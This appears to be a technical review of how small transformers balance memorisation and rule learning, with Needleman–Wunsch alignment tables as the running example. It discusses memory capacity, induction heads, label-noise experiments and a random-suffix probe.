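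Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, explain how the best matrix improves on the plain sum. In the plain sum, the correct scores vary widely, so some are much higher than they need to be while others are lower than a rival score. The best matrix raises the correct scores to just above the highest rival scores.

These results assume that every cue has its own output, which isn't true of the NW task. NW scores for five-letter strings lie between −25 and 25, so there are at most 51 different outputs. The correct output therefore has fewer rivals, but each rival picks up interference from all the cues that share it. If 10,000 cues were divided evenly among 50 outputs, each rival would have 200 cues and typically reach √(200/384), or about 0.7, instead of 0.26. The strongest of the 49 rivals would usually beat the correct output, so a plain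 sum of grids would be a poor way to store the NW remainder.

### Feed-forward layers as stores

A feed-forward layer can store the same kind of pair with less interference. It has many hidden units, and unit m has a list of incoming weights k_m, a list of outgoing weights v_m and an adjustable threshold b_m. For an input vector x, the layer's output is:

Σ v_m · f(k_m · x − b_m), summed over all units

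In the simplest case, f leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A unit's incoming weights are the cue and its outgoing weights are the stored output, as in the matrix, but the layer can now filter out weak matches. With a threshold of 0.3, a unit whose cue matches the input exactly passes on 0.7 of its stored output. A unit with an unrelated cue almost never responds, because reaching the threshold would take an overlap about six times the typical size.

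This method needs one unit per pair. The six-layer NW model has 1,536 hidden units in each layer, or 9,216 in total, while its largest training set has 100,000 tables with 25 variable cells each. To memorise whole examples on that scale, the model would have to spread each answer over many units and use each unit for many answers.

*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) reports experiments in which a feed-forward memory was trained to link each number x to its remainder after division by 32. The number of pairs it could store grew in proportion to its parameters. It avoided the logarithmic penalty in the matrix formula because there were only 32 possible outputs, however many inputs there were. In this respect, the experiment is closer to the NW task than the matrix theory is.

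How training arranges the sharing is poorly understood. Even for random pairs in a one-layer network, nobody can yet say exactly how the lookup works. One way to test our understanding is to set the weights by hand and see whether the network stores as much as a trained one. A 2026 attempt assigned each output a set of units that stay inactive whenever that output is correct. When 90% accuracy was enough, this network stored about a tenth as many random pairs as a trained network of the same shape. The trained network seemed to do the opposite, identifying outputs by which units were active.

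### How much fits

We can measure how much a model has memorised without knowing the mechanism. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained transformers on strings of random tokens, which contain no pattern to learn. They measured memorisation as the number of bits the trained model's predictions saved in writing the strings down. As they enlarged the dataset, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at the model's capacity.

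The capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter. It averaged 3.51 in models that stored each weight in 16 bits and 3.83 in models that used 32, so doubling the precision added little. The estimates ranged from 2.9 to 4.2 across 16 combinations of depth and width.

Other experiments give lower figures:

- Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, had a two-layer transformer memorise a random number for every pair of numbers from 1 to 512. It got 80.5% of the 262,144 answers right, which comes to 2.88 bits per parameter.
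- *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits, based on synthetic facts.
- *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) studies small sets of extra weights added to a finished language model. The highest figure for one such model was 2.00 bits per added parameter. This is a lower bound, because training was short and the measure ignored sequences that the model had only partly learned.
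- Song and Ye found only 0.785 bits in two-layer transformers that memorised one random label per short input.

These experiments differ in their data, training length and method of counting bits, so they may not share a single constant. Zhong and Andreas also tried training only the vectors for the input and output tokens, leaving every internal layer at its random starting values. The model then memorised 4.5% of the answers, which suggests that the internal layers normally store most of them.

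With the usual layout, the six-layer model for the NW task has about 10.6 million weights in its attention and feed-forward layers. That gives it room for about 8 million bits at the lowest capacity estimate and 38 million at 3.6 bits per parameter. Without any of the rule, each of the 25 cells would be an arbitrary choice among 51 scores, and memorising 100,000 tables would take about 14 million bits. If a partial rule had already narrowed every cell to two candidates, memorising the correct choices would take at most 2.5 million. So at the lowest estimate, the model might be unable to memorise the whole training set but still have ample room to memorise what the partial rule leaves over.

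### Separate entries or a shared map

So far, the vectors for cues and outputs have been arbitrary, but transformers learn these vectors and can store information in them. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) returned to the task in which Bachmann and Nagarajan's transformers had failed to choose the right first road. They made the model memorise one very large map, link by link, instead of giving it the map in the prompt. It also memorised the complete routes to some of the map's endpoints. The model could then write routes to other endpoints, although it had never seen those routes from end to end.

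It is hard to explain how the model chooses the right first road if it stores every link as a separate entry. It would have to chain together as many lookups as the route has links, and training doesn't reward the intermediate steps. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that the model instead gave similar vectors to places close together on the map, so it could find the way by comparing vectors. They call this geometric memory. In an associative memory, the score that links u to v is Φ(u)ᵀWΦ(v), where Φ gives the vector for each place and W holds the stored links. In the simplest geometric memory, the score is just Φ(u)ᵀΦ(v), and the vectors hold the map. Retrieval becomes less exact, but the model gains information about places that never appeared together in training.

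Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, found a similar arrangement for random facts. Their one-layer models learned up to 16 facts about each of 4,096 subjects. Each subject's vector contained a sum of all its answers, and the feed-forward layer selected the right one for the question. To check this, they froze a trained model, made up a new set of facts and calculated subject vectors that would encode them. The frozen feed-forward layer got a substantial share of the new facts right without further training. It was therefore working mainly as a general selector rather than storing the facts, which the model's perfect recall alone would not have shown.

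When the vectors were too small to hold everything, 78% to 84% of the wrong answers were true of the right subject but answered a different question, compared with 0.37% expected by chance. In a comparison at similar accuracy, models whose input vectors stayed random made this kind of error less often (39% against 84%).

Memorising doesn't always produce such a map. In *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026) trained transformers on networks of 60 points until they could name a valid next point at least 99.9% of the time. For a simple chain or loop, distances between the learned vectors were almost unrelated to distances along the network (rank correlation 0.04). For a network of local links with some random shortcuts, the correlation was 0.63. Reddy and colleagues conclude that geometry appears only when the task leaves few equally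 good ways to encode the points.

The two groups used different networks and training tasks, so their results may be compatible. Together, they show that we can infer little about the form of the memory from perfect recall. Either form could occur in an NW model. If the vectors for scores lay in numerical order, for instance, a model with an overloaded memory would tend to write −8 in place of −9. If the memory instead held separate entries with random vectors, any wrong score would be about equally likely. But a near miss could also come from faulty arithmetic.

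### What the cue contains

A stored answer can apply to one input or to many, depending on the cue that triggers it. By the time a vector reaches a feed-forward layer, attention may have added information from any earlier position. A unit in that layer can respond to one complete input if the vector carries all ten letters of the two strings. When the vector carries only a few letters, or the cell to the left, the unit responds to every input with those same letters or that same cell.

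The threshold also affects how many inputs a unit responds to. Suppose the vector is a sum of ten parts at right angles, one for each letter in its position, scaled to length 1. Two inputs that share nine letters then overlap by 0.9, and two that share eight overlap by 0.8. A unit with a threshold of 0.95 responds to only one input. At 0.75, it also responds to the 435 inputs that differ from that one in one or two letters. Whole-example memorisation and lookup by fragment are therefore two ends of a range, and training can move a unit along it by changing only the threshold.

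Fragments also appear more often in training than complete inputs do. Each complete input appears once per pass through the data, while three particular letters in fixed positions appear in one example out of 64, or about 1,560 times in 100,000. A fragment that usually predicts the right answer therefore gets many consistent updates, as a rule does, and the model should learn it long before it memorises individual tables.

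The NW task offers many fragments that are always right. The score in row i and column j depends only on the first i letters of one string and the first j letters of the other. The top-left cells therefore have few possible cases:

| Letters that determine the cell | Number of cells | Possible combinations | Average appearances in 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 6 | 16 to 256 | 390 or more |
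| 5 or 6 | 9 | 1,024 or 4,096 | 98 or 24 |
| 7 | 4 | 16,384 | 6 |
| 8 | 3 | 65,536 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 2 | 262,144 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,048,576 | 0.1 |

A model that did no arithmetic and only stored the score for every combination of letters it had seen would still get many held-out answers right. It would get the first 19 of the 25 variable cells right almost every time, because it would have seen nearly all their combinations. It would have stored about 78% of the combinations for the cells that depend on eight letters and about 32% for those that depend on nine. It could only guess the last cell, because a held-out input is by definition a new combination of ten letters.

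This model would get about 88% of the variable cells right on inputs it had never seen, but it would get hardly any complete tables right. A researcher who measured accuracy cell by cell might well conclude that it had learned most of the rule. The first 19 cells need about 91,000 entries, or roughly half a million bits, which is only 6% of the lowest estimate of the model's capacity.

There is no evidence that the NW models work this way, and a transformer would probably find shorter fragments that use the neighbouring scores.

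### Copying from the table

A transformer writing an NW table row by row has another source of answers, because the cells to the left of and above each new cell are already in the context. The left neighbour is the last token written, and the upper neighbour is six places before the new cell if the rows have only scores between them.

An attention head can select an earlier token by its position or by its content. A head needs only position to fetch the upper neighbour, because the distance is the same for every cell. After the head copies the score, a feed-forward layer can convert it into the score minus 5 using at most 51 stored entries. The model doesn't need attention for the left neighbour.

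Copying the left neighbour and subtracting 5 fills many cells correctly. In the first row below the border, each cell compares the same letter with the next letter of the other string. Apart from the gap penalties, the score depends only on whether there has been a match so far, so the shortcut fails only where the first match occurs. With random letters, it is right 81% of the time in the second variable cell of that row, and 86%, 89% and 92% in the next three. Copying the upper neighbour and subtracting 5 works equally often in the first column after the border.

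Teacher forcing makes this shortcut look better than it is. Suppose the row's letter is A and the other string is CAGTG, so that the first match is in the second cell. Suppose also that the model has learned the first cell separately and uses the shortcut for the rest:

| | C | A | G | T | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct scores | −4 | 0 | −5 | −10 | −15 |
| Shortcut, given the correct earlier cells | −4 | −9 | −5 | −10 | −15 |
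| Shortcut, given its own earlier output | −4 | −9 | −14 | −19 | −24 |

During training, the model makes one mistake in this row. The correct 0 then replaces its −9 in the context, and the shortcut works again from there. In free generation, the −9 stays and the next three cells are wrong as well. The training loss counts only the first mistake, so training does less to correct the shortcut than it would if the loss counted all four wrong cells.

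Copying a neighbour and subtracting 5 is also one of the three options in the NW rule. The full rule compares this option with the other two, whereas the shortcut uses it every time. So a head that copies the upper neighbour could be part of either a partial rule or the complete algorithm. Copying would help fit the remainder if the model had memorised when to use it, for example by storing a few letter combinations after which copying gives the right answer.

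### Continuing a repeated pattern

Some heads find their target by content. The best-known case is the induction head, which works with another head in an earlier layer. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, the two heads predict B when A appears again. The earlier head attaches to each token a record of the one before it, so B is marked as preceded by A. At the second A, the induction head attends to positions with that mark and copies B from there. If A has appeared several times, the head averages over the tokens that followed it.

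Transformers can learn to look up an answer in their input with little training. Zhong and Andreas gave two-layer transformers a list of letters, each followed by a number, and then repeated one of the letters. The larger models always gave the number that had followed that letter, even though only their token and position vectors were trained and their internal layers kept their random starting values. Their attention patterns resembled those of induction heads.

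An NW table has repeated patterns too. When the two strings begin with the same letter, the top border and the row below it read:

0, −5, −10, −15, −20, −25

−5, 5, 0, −5, −10, −15

After the 0 in the second row, an induction head would find the 0 at the start of the table, which is followed by −5, and correctly predict −5. After the −10, it would correctly predict −15. After the −5 in between, it would find two earlier −5s, one followed by −10 and one by 5, and split its prediction between those two values. It would do all this without using the letters or subtracting. Further down the table, this method would often fail, because the score after a 0 depends on the letters and on the row above.

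### When copying competes with memory

Copying and memory might work together in an NW model, but they compete in a simpler task. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, which are sequences in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. They fixed K ten-state chains in advance and drew every training sequence from one of them. A model can predict the next state by counting what has happened so far in the sequence, or by working out which of the K chains it is seeing and recalling that chain's probabilities from its weights.

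Either approach can use the frequencies of single states or of neighbouring pairs, which gives four strategies. Gibson and colleagues found a phase of training for each and traced the circuits by cutting connections one at a time:

- **Counting single states:** The first attention layer averages over the whole sequence, and a feed-forward layer turns the average directly into a prediction.
- **Counting pairs:** A head in the first layer records the previous state, and an induction head in the second collects whatever followed earlier cases of the current state.
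- **Recognising the chain by single states:** The first layer averages over the sequence as before, but the feed-forward layers combine the result with the current state to recall a stored chain.
- **Recognising the chain by pairs:** The first layer encodes neighbouring pairs, the second averages them into a summary, and the last feed-forward layer uses the summary and the current state to recall the chain's probabilities.

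The summary works as a cue for which stored chain to use. When Gibson and colleagues took the summary from a sequence of one chain and inserted it while the model was reading a sequence from another, the model predicted according to the first chain. Since the summary is an average, it hardly depends on the exact sequence. The model can therefore do well on new sequences from a stored chain, but it fails on new chains. This is memory, but it would look like generalisation in a test that used only new sequences from the stored chains.

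The number of chains in the training data determined which circuit a model ended up using. Every model began by counting single states. Models trained on fewer than about 94 chains then memorised them, while those trained on more abruptly formed an induction head, which works on any chain. At intermediate numbers of chains, up to a limit that the researchers estimate at about 7,000, models generalised for a while and then memorised the chains.

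They attribute the boundary at 94 to the relative speeds at which the two circuits learn. Whichever circuit predicts better early on gets more weight in the output, which reduces the gradient that reaches the other. To test this, they made the induction circuit learn more slowly without changing what the model could compute, and the boundary roughly doubled. When they sped up memorisation by giving the model the identity of the chain in its input, the boundary rose tenfold. The theory in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* also rests on relative learning speeds, and in the task studied there, limits on capacity did not explain which circuit came to dominate.

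### Partial solutions on a plateau

The Markov-chain models also show why a transformer can be stuck with a partial solution for a long time. A model's training loss stayed almost level while it was counting single states, then dropped sharply once it formed the induction head.

Gibson and colleagues explain the delay using a simplified transformer with a few adjustable numbers. The two most important control how strongly the first layer attends to the previous state and how strongly the second layer searches for a match. Improving either alone brings almost no benefit, because the second layer's search needs a record of previous states from the first layer, and that record is useless without the search. The model therefore starts on a nearly flat part of the loss.

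The model leaves this plateau because of weak correlations in the data. For example, a chain is slightly more likely than average to return to the state it was in two steps earlier, which slightly favours attention to the previous state. When the researchers removed this correlation from the training sequences, attention to the previous state grew more slowly at first, with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it.

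At the start of training, before the plateau, one path through the simplified model predicts that the last state will occur again. This is a bad prediction on average, and training quickly removes it. Counting single states lasts as a partial solution because it is right often enough.

In models with few chains, memorisation replaces this partial solution before the induction head forms. Similarly, an NW model that had learned the easy options might start relying on memory before it learned to compare them. The analogy is loose because the Markov task has two complete solutions, either of which can replace the other, whereas copying is rarely enough by itself in an NW table. The NW model would have to combine copying with whatever it has learned of the rule.

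### What this leaves open for the NW models

Nobody seems to have traced the circuits of a model trained on NW tables, so we don't know which of these methods such a model uses to fit the remainder. Finding a copying head would not tell us which, since the full algorithm also has to fetch the neighbouring scores. A researcher would have to find out whether the model chooses one neighbour over another by comparing the options or by relying on a stored cue.

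## Does memorising bypass the rule or build on it?

A model that has stored an answer might retrieve it without applying the rule, or it might apply the rule and then change the result. Researchers have looked for evidence inside networks trained with label noise, wrong answers planted in the training data. A network can fit these wrong answers, like random labels, only by memorising them.

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, did this with small transformers trained from scratch on two tasks. The first was adding two numbers between 1000 and 4999. The training set had 40,000 sums, and in the main experiments 5% of them (2,000) had a wrong total. Every digit of each wrong total differed from the true digit in the same place, so correct addition could not produce any of its digits.

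The second task used questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The training data stated separately that Drew is Adam's mentor and that Drew has a crush on Helen. To answer a new question of this kind, the model has to find Drew first and then Helen. Du and colleagues call the intermediate person, here Drew, the bridge entity. The model trained on 6,400 questions, again with some planted answers.

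The analysis covers only the first token of each answer, which is the first digit of a total or the name of a person. In the addition task, the first digit largely determines the remaining digits. When the researchers gave a trained model a mislabelled sum and the correct first digit, it completed the correct total almost perfectly, even though it was trained only on the wrong total for that sum.

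By the end of training, the models were nearly perfect on the correctly labelled examples, the planted answers and the held-out inputs. Earlier in training, the addition model answered the mislabelled sums with the correct digit, although it had never seen that digit as the answer to those sums. By step 4,000 at the latest, it gave the correct digit close to 100% of the time. It started switching to the planted digits only after step 5,000, by which point it had seen each planted answer about 250 times. The order was the same for the questions, but the model never reached 100% on the correct answers to the mislabelled ones.

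### Traces of the correct answer

Du and colleagues considered two explanations for the switch. The model might have two separate mechanisms, so that on a mislabelled example it skips the calculation and retrieves the planted answer. Or it might calculate the correct answer for every example and then override it on the mislabelled ones. If it skips the calculation, the correct answer should leave no trace in the hidden layers.

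For addition, the researchers looked for traces of the correct answer using the logit lens, which treats the vector after an early layer as if it were the final one and reads off the token the model would predict. On mislabelled sums, the vector after layer 2 gave the correct digit about 50% of the time and the planted digit about 10%. After layer 3, the last layer, these figures were about 0% and 100%. The researchers also trained a larger model from scratch on the same task, using the design of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, and saw a similar sequence.

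For the questions, Du and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict the answer from a layer's vectors. On mislabelled questions, a probe at layer 5 found the correct person more than 30% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. They conclude that the models calculate the correct answer and then override it.

The 50% figure is about what a model would score if it added the thousands digits and ignored the carry. The first digit of the total also depends on whether the lower digits produce a carry, which happens in about half of all sums. Such a model would correctly give 7 for 3536 + 4028, but it would also give 7 for 3536 + 4528, where the answer is 8064. Layer 2 may therefore contain only a partial rule, with the carry added later.

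### An answer can be present but unused

Finding a quantity in a hidden layer doesn't show that the model uses it. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, found a clear case of this in arithmetic. Their transformers received a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and had to give the digit at that position when N is written in base B:

digit = ⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod B" means the remainder after dividing by B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, the quotient is about 15.9, which rounds down to 15, and 15 mod 16 is 15.

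Three such models averaged 99.83% on held-out combinations of N and B. Linear probes recovered the quotient N / B^D from the vectors at token D's position with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. These results are consistent with the model working through the formula and using the quotient to produce the answer.

Darade and Thorat then replaced what the answer positions read from the position of D with the corresponding information from another input. If the answer positions were reading the quotient, the output should have changed whenever the other input had a different N, B or D. When only N or only B differed, the output never changed. When only D differed, the model gave the other input's answer 99.84% of the time. So the answer positions were reading D from that position, not the quotient.

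Probes could also recover much of this information before training. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, similarly found that the hidden layers of image networks trained on partly shuffled labels often held more information about the true labels than could be seen in their outputs. But the same kind of probe also did much better than chance on untrained networks. An untrained model would therefore be a better baseline for Du and colleagues' 30% than the 5% expected from guessing.

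This problem affects the logit lens less than it affects a trained probe. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the existing vector, so a digit that leads after layer 2 will also lead at the end unless the last layer outweighs it. In about half of the mislabelled sums, therefore, the last layer had to override a correct digit.

### Does the memory need the calculation?

Du and colleagues also ran a causal test on the questions. The model needs the bridge entity to answer a new question, but it could memorise a planted answer without using that entity. The researchers removed the directions in a layer's vectors that let a linear probe identify the bridge entity, until the probe's accuracy fell below 10%. They then let the model finish its calculation.

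The planted answers became substantially less likely, especially when the removal was at layer 2. The effect on correct answers to held-out questions was even larger. So to recall a planted answer about Adam, the model relied partly on having worked out Drew. It can't have relied on Drew alone, because on average 20 questions share the same bridge entity and second relation, and only about one of them has a planted answer. The model must also have used Adam or the first relation to pick out that question.

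The researchers also traced the circuits for correct and planted answers, and found that the circuit for planted answers often contained the one for correct answers. On the addition task, this result adds little evidence because the circuit for planted answers included a very large share of the model's connections, so it would overlap with almost any other circuit.

### One key or many cues?

The other pair of hypotheses concerns how the model stores planted answers. Under the lookup hypothesis, as Du and colleagues define it, certain tokens and intermediate results form a key, and retrieval fails if the key doesn't match. Under the distributed hypothesis, many parts of the input each contribute to the planted answer, so the model can often still produce it when one part is missing.

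To decide between them, the researchers disabled attention heads by making every token attend only to itself. In the question task, they disabled the heads that read the first person, the first relation or the second relation. Each time, this badly damaged the correct answers to held-out questions and did less damage to the planted answers. In the addition task, disabling the heads that read the thousands digits also hurt correct answers more than planted ones. Disabling the heads that read the hundreds digits hurt planted answers about as much as that, but had little effect on correct answers, since those digits affect the first digit of the total only through the carry. Du and colleagues take the milder damage to planted answers as evidence for distributed storage.

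This counts against a lookup that needs an exact match on every digit, but a lookup can work with fewer digits. There are 16 million possible sums and only 2,000 planted totals. If the model lost both hundreds digits, the other six would still distinguish 160,000 cases, and only about one in 80 of the sums with planted totals would share its six digits with another. A model could also store several entries for each planted total, each using a different set of digits, and lose only some of them when a head stops working. Correct addition has no such backup, because nothing else in the input can replace the thousands digits. Losing a head would therefore damage planted answers less than correct addition under either hypothesis.

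Redundant cues seem to be common in language. *Understanding Memorization in Large Language Models*, a master's thesis (Álvarez Lucendo, 2026), cites earlier evidence that models can often recall a memorised string from a small part of its context. In the thesis's own experiments, changing individual cues in natural text made no detectable difference to memorisation, probably because the text contained so many others.

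Disabling more and more heads together would be more informative, because it would show how many cues the model can lose before it can no longer produce a memorised answer. Even so, a lookup with enough overlapping entries would behave much like distributed storage, so there would be little difference left between the two.

### Outlier heuristics

The most concrete evidence comes from single neurons, the hidden units of the feed-forward layers. Du and colleagues compared the finished model with a copy saved at step 1,000, before it had memorised the wrong totals planted in the training data. They looked for the neuron that mattered most to one of these mislabelled examples, 3536 + 4028 = 6108 (the true total is 7564).

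In the early copy, that neuron responded strongly to totals between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. A neuron like this supplies only a rough hint about the range of the total. The model gets the digit by combining many such hints, which researchers call heuristics.

For 3536 + 4028, the neuron's activation was 2.07 in the early copy and 0.18 in the finished model. It still responded to the same ranges in general, though more noisily. The model had kept the heuristic but made an exception for this sum, which reduced support for the correct total and allowed the model to output the planted one. Du and colleagues call this an outlier heuristic and found the same kind of exception for other planted totals.

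They then tested whole layers by replacing the activations of a higher feed-forward layer in the finished model with those from the early copy. The model lost much of its ability to produce planted totals, and its accuracy on held-out sums returned to 100%. Much of the memorisation therefore came from changes in those layers.

The outlier heuristic explains how a memory changes the output, but not how the neuron detects the exception. The sums 3536 + 4028 and 3537 + 4028 have almost the same total, so a neuron that responded only to the total would treat them alike. Either its incoming weights or an earlier layer must pick out the particular digits of the mislabelled sum, and that step could itself be a lookup. Restoring a layer's old activations can't show whether it is, because doing so would also erase any separate lookup that had formed in that layer.

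### Networks that keep rule and memory apart

Memorisation doesn't always depend on the rule. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained a two-layer network without attention on addition modulo 97, with random labels on 35% of the training examples. The network fitted nearly all of the random labels and also got nearly all held-out sums right.

Some of the network's neurons had weights that rose and fell in regular waves, which is how such networks carry out this kind of addition, and the others did not. When Doshi and colleagues removed the neurons without waves, starting with the least regular, the network gradually stopped reproducing the random labels it had memorised but still got held-out sums right. When they removed the most regular neurons first, its accuracy on held-out sums fell but it still reproduced the random labels. The network could therefore recall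 what it had memorised without the neurons it used for the rule. In the transformers Du and colleagues studied, by contrast, disrupting the calculation also impaired recall of what had been memorised.

The separation isn't general even for this task. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained similar networks on sums that wrap around at 113, with up to 80% wrong labels. At 80%, the networks did poorly on held-out sums, but their accuracy became nearly perfect when the researchers kept only the strongest wave in each neuron's weights and removed the rest. The networks had learned the rule, but the memorised labels interfered with their answers. The removed part of the weights still produced many of the wrong labels.

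Selecting whole neurons worked much less well. Liu and Lu conclude that the rule was spread across the network and that many neurons served both purposes. Doshi and colleagues' main network squared each neuron's input, while the networks with 80% wrong labels set negative inputs to zero. This might explain why the results differ, though the two studies also differed in other ways. Whether a memory has its own neurons may therefore depend on details of the network unrelated to the task.

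The filtering method works only because researchers know the form of the rule in advance. To apply it to the NW task, they would first need to know what the rule looks like in the weights.

### Memorised text

Language models also memorise passages that contain no errors. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) studied GPT-Neo-125M, which has 125 million parameters. They collected 4,047 Wikipedia passages that the model could continue exactly, and shortened the opening of each until the model failed to reproduce the rest. This let them look for one circuit that starts the recall of a passage and another that keeps it going.

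The circuit for starting a passage had 141 connections, or 0.43% of the model's total. When the researchers disrupted it partway through a passage, the model chose the memorised next token in 12% of cases, down from 97%, so it also helped the model continue a passage. The circuits for continuing a passage, the smallest of which had 14 connections, did poorly at starting one.

Lasy and colleagues suggest that a small trigger controls when the model uses memorised text, while the text is stored throughout the model. If so, the two storage hypotheses of Du and colleagues could both be partly right, since a specific cue would give access to a distributed memory. The evidence for a trigger is tentative. The circuits accounted for the model's behaviour when Lasy and colleagues disrupted them with activations from carefully matched passages, but not when they used zeros or averages.

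In *For Better or for Worse, Transformers Seek Patterns for Memorization*, Panwar, Weiss and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on mixtures of datasets and followed memorisation during training. The models memorised each dataset in a burst rather than steadily, and the bursts came in a consistent order. Patterns that were easy to learn also tended to help with unseen data, while more complex ones did not. When a dataset had little or no pattern, larger models sometimes memorised it later than smaller ones, which Panwar and colleagues call "overthinking".

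They conclude that models memorise by recognising patterns, which fits the idea that memory builds on what a model has already learned. But a burst in a training curve could also come from separate stored entries if the cues for all the sequences in a dataset are equally hard to find. Álvarez Lucendo found that the number of earlier tokens a model must combine to identify a sequence helps predict how quickly it memorises artificial sequences. In some of those experiments, models memorised random strings faster than natural text, so more structure doesn't always make a sequence easier to memorise.

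### From planted errors to a remainder

Unlike a model with a partly learned rule, the models that Du and colleagues trained with planted errors learned the rule almost completely before they memorised anything. They also had to memorise only a small share of the answers, at noise rates of 2%, 5% and 10%, and the researchers expect generalisation to collapse eventually as the rate rises. A partial rule can leave a larger share to memorise. For Rule 110 it is one combination of parents in eight, and it may be many more cells for a model that knows only the diagonal option in the NW task.

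The remainder also differs from a planted error in that it agrees with the full rule. At first, both are exceptions to the part of the rule that the model has learned. Training pushes the model's value for the second interior cell for AC and AG from −9 to 0, much as it pushed the addition model's answer to 3536 + 4028 from 7564 to 6108. The two corrections differ in how they affect other training examples. If the exception for 3536 + 4028 spread to similar sums, the model would get those wrong, so training keeps the exception narrow. An adjustment that corrects the cell for AC and AG also corrects the same kind of cell in many other tables, so training favours applying it more widely.

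The narrow exceptions that Du and colleagues found may therefore result from planting errors. In a remainder, similar adjustments could widen until they become the missing part of the rule, or they could stay narrow if the model fits the last training answers first. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) found in *Memorization Sinks* that when language models memorise sequences resembling ordinary text, the memories become entangled with general language abilities and are hard to remove. A remainder resembles the rest of its training data at least as closely, so the adjustments that fit it might also be harder to separate from the rule than those that fit planted errors.

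The neuron comparison could be repeated on the NW task by saving copies of a model before and after it fits its last training cells, then finding the neurons that changed most. A neuron that changed for only one pair of strings would suggest memorisation, while one that changed for every cell with the same letters and neighbouring scores would mean the model had learned more of the rule.

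## What does the random-suffix probe measure, and what did it find?

So and colleagues' random-suffix probe is a black-box test. It needs only a model's inputs, outputs and training record, whereas comparing neurons requires access to the model's weights. So and colleagues added a short random string to the end of every training answer, then compared how quickly models learned the string and the Needleman–Wunsch (NW) table before it. Models can only memorise the string, because no rule produces it. They can get the table right by memory, by the rule or by a mixture of the two.

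### The set-up

So and colleagues drew training sets from the 1,048,576 possible pairs of five-letter strings. The sets contained 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000, 5,000, 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 examples. They tested the models on held-out pairs.

The models are small decoder-only transformers, the usual type for language models. A model with D layers has D attention heads in each layer, vectors of 64·D numbers and feed-forward layers of 256·D hidden units. The researchers tried three to six layers, with six as the standard. They started from random weights and trained with AdamW, a common optimiser, using a weight decay of 0.1 and a learning rate that fell from 0.001 to 0.0001. Each run lasted at most 50,000 updates of 160 examples each, with measurements every 100 updates. The main experiments had five runs for each dataset size.

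For the probe, every training example received its own string of four random bits, such as 0110, which stayed the same throughout training. So and colleagues then tracked four quantities:

- A_T, the exact-match accuracy on the tables of training examples
- A_V, the exact-match accuracy on the tables of held-out inputs
- A_R, the training accuracy on the random suffixes
- G = A_T − A_R, the train-random gap

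If a model gets 70% of the training tables and 20% of the suffixes right, for example, G is 0.5.

### The results the probe was meant to explain

In earlier experiments without a suffix, So and colleagues trained the same models and counted the updates they needed to reach various levels of accuracy. Near the dataset size at which models began to get some held-out tables right, adding examples could reduce the updates needed to fit 98% of the training tables. A model that memorised each table separately should need more updates for more tables.

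Held-out accuracy reached 98% in the fewest updates at an intermediate dataset size. Models trained on more data needed more updates, and models trained on less data took longer or never reached 98%. The pattern held at every depth tested and with strings of four letters. It also held with batches of 80 and 320, although the best dataset size shifted.

Direct multiplication, in which a model writes only the product of two three-digit numbers, showed no such slowdown with up to 500,000 examples. The slowdown did appear on larger datasets for four-digit multiplication with the partial products written out, and for tables of edit distance, which counts the single-letter changes needed to turn one string into another.

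The slowdown disappears when training time is counted in passes over the data. One pass takes about 63 updates with 10,000 examples and 625 with 100,000. For example, a model that needed 10,000 updates on the smaller set and 20,000 on the larger would go through the smaller set 160 times and the larger one only 32 times. Larger datasets also needed fewer passes in So and colleagues' work. An update takes about the same computation whatever the size of the dataset, so the slowdown does make training more expensive, but it doesn't mean that the model learned less from each example.

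The averages leave out any run that failed to reach the threshold within 50,000 updates, and a dataset size was included even if only one of its runs succeeded. This makes training look faster than it was at sizes where many runs failed. It would hide some of the slowdown at the largest sizes, and at small sizes it could make the best dataset size look smaller than it is.

### Which came first, the table or the suffix?

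On the smallest datasets, accuracy on the tables and on the suffixes rose at about the same time, while held-out accuracy stayed low. On larger datasets, the models fitted the tables well before the suffixes, even though a suffix is only four bits long.

In the first version of the paper, So and colleagues report that held-out accuracy (A_V) began to rise when the gap G became positive, and that the two were nearly equal for a while afterwards. They rewrite this as A_T ≈ A_R + A_V. They suggest that suffix accuracy (A_R) shows how much the model has memorised, that held-out accuracy shows how much of the rule it has learned, and that the two together account for its accuracy on the training tables (A_T). The relation stops holding later, because a model that has learned the rule gets the training tables right whether or not it has memorised anything.

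### Two versions of the explanation

The first version attributes the slowdown to two opposing effects. More data helps the model find the rule, but once it has most of the rule, each extra table mainly adds details that it must fit individually. On large datasets, this residual fitting outweighs the benefit. So and colleagues use A_R as a proxy for residual fitting, and argue that multiplication shows no slowdown because its answers are short. *A Data-Scaling Sweet Spot in Structured Algorithmic Learning*, a conference abstract of the same work, also treats the probe as support for this interpretation, and adds that the gap between table and suffix widens in the regimes where held-out accuracy improves.

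The later version is more cautious. It calls the suffix a "separate reference" whose accuracy is "not a calibrated estimate" of residual fitting in the table. It applies the relation between G and A_V only to the start of learning. It also adds a second cause for the slowdown: lower-order signals weaken as the dataset grows.

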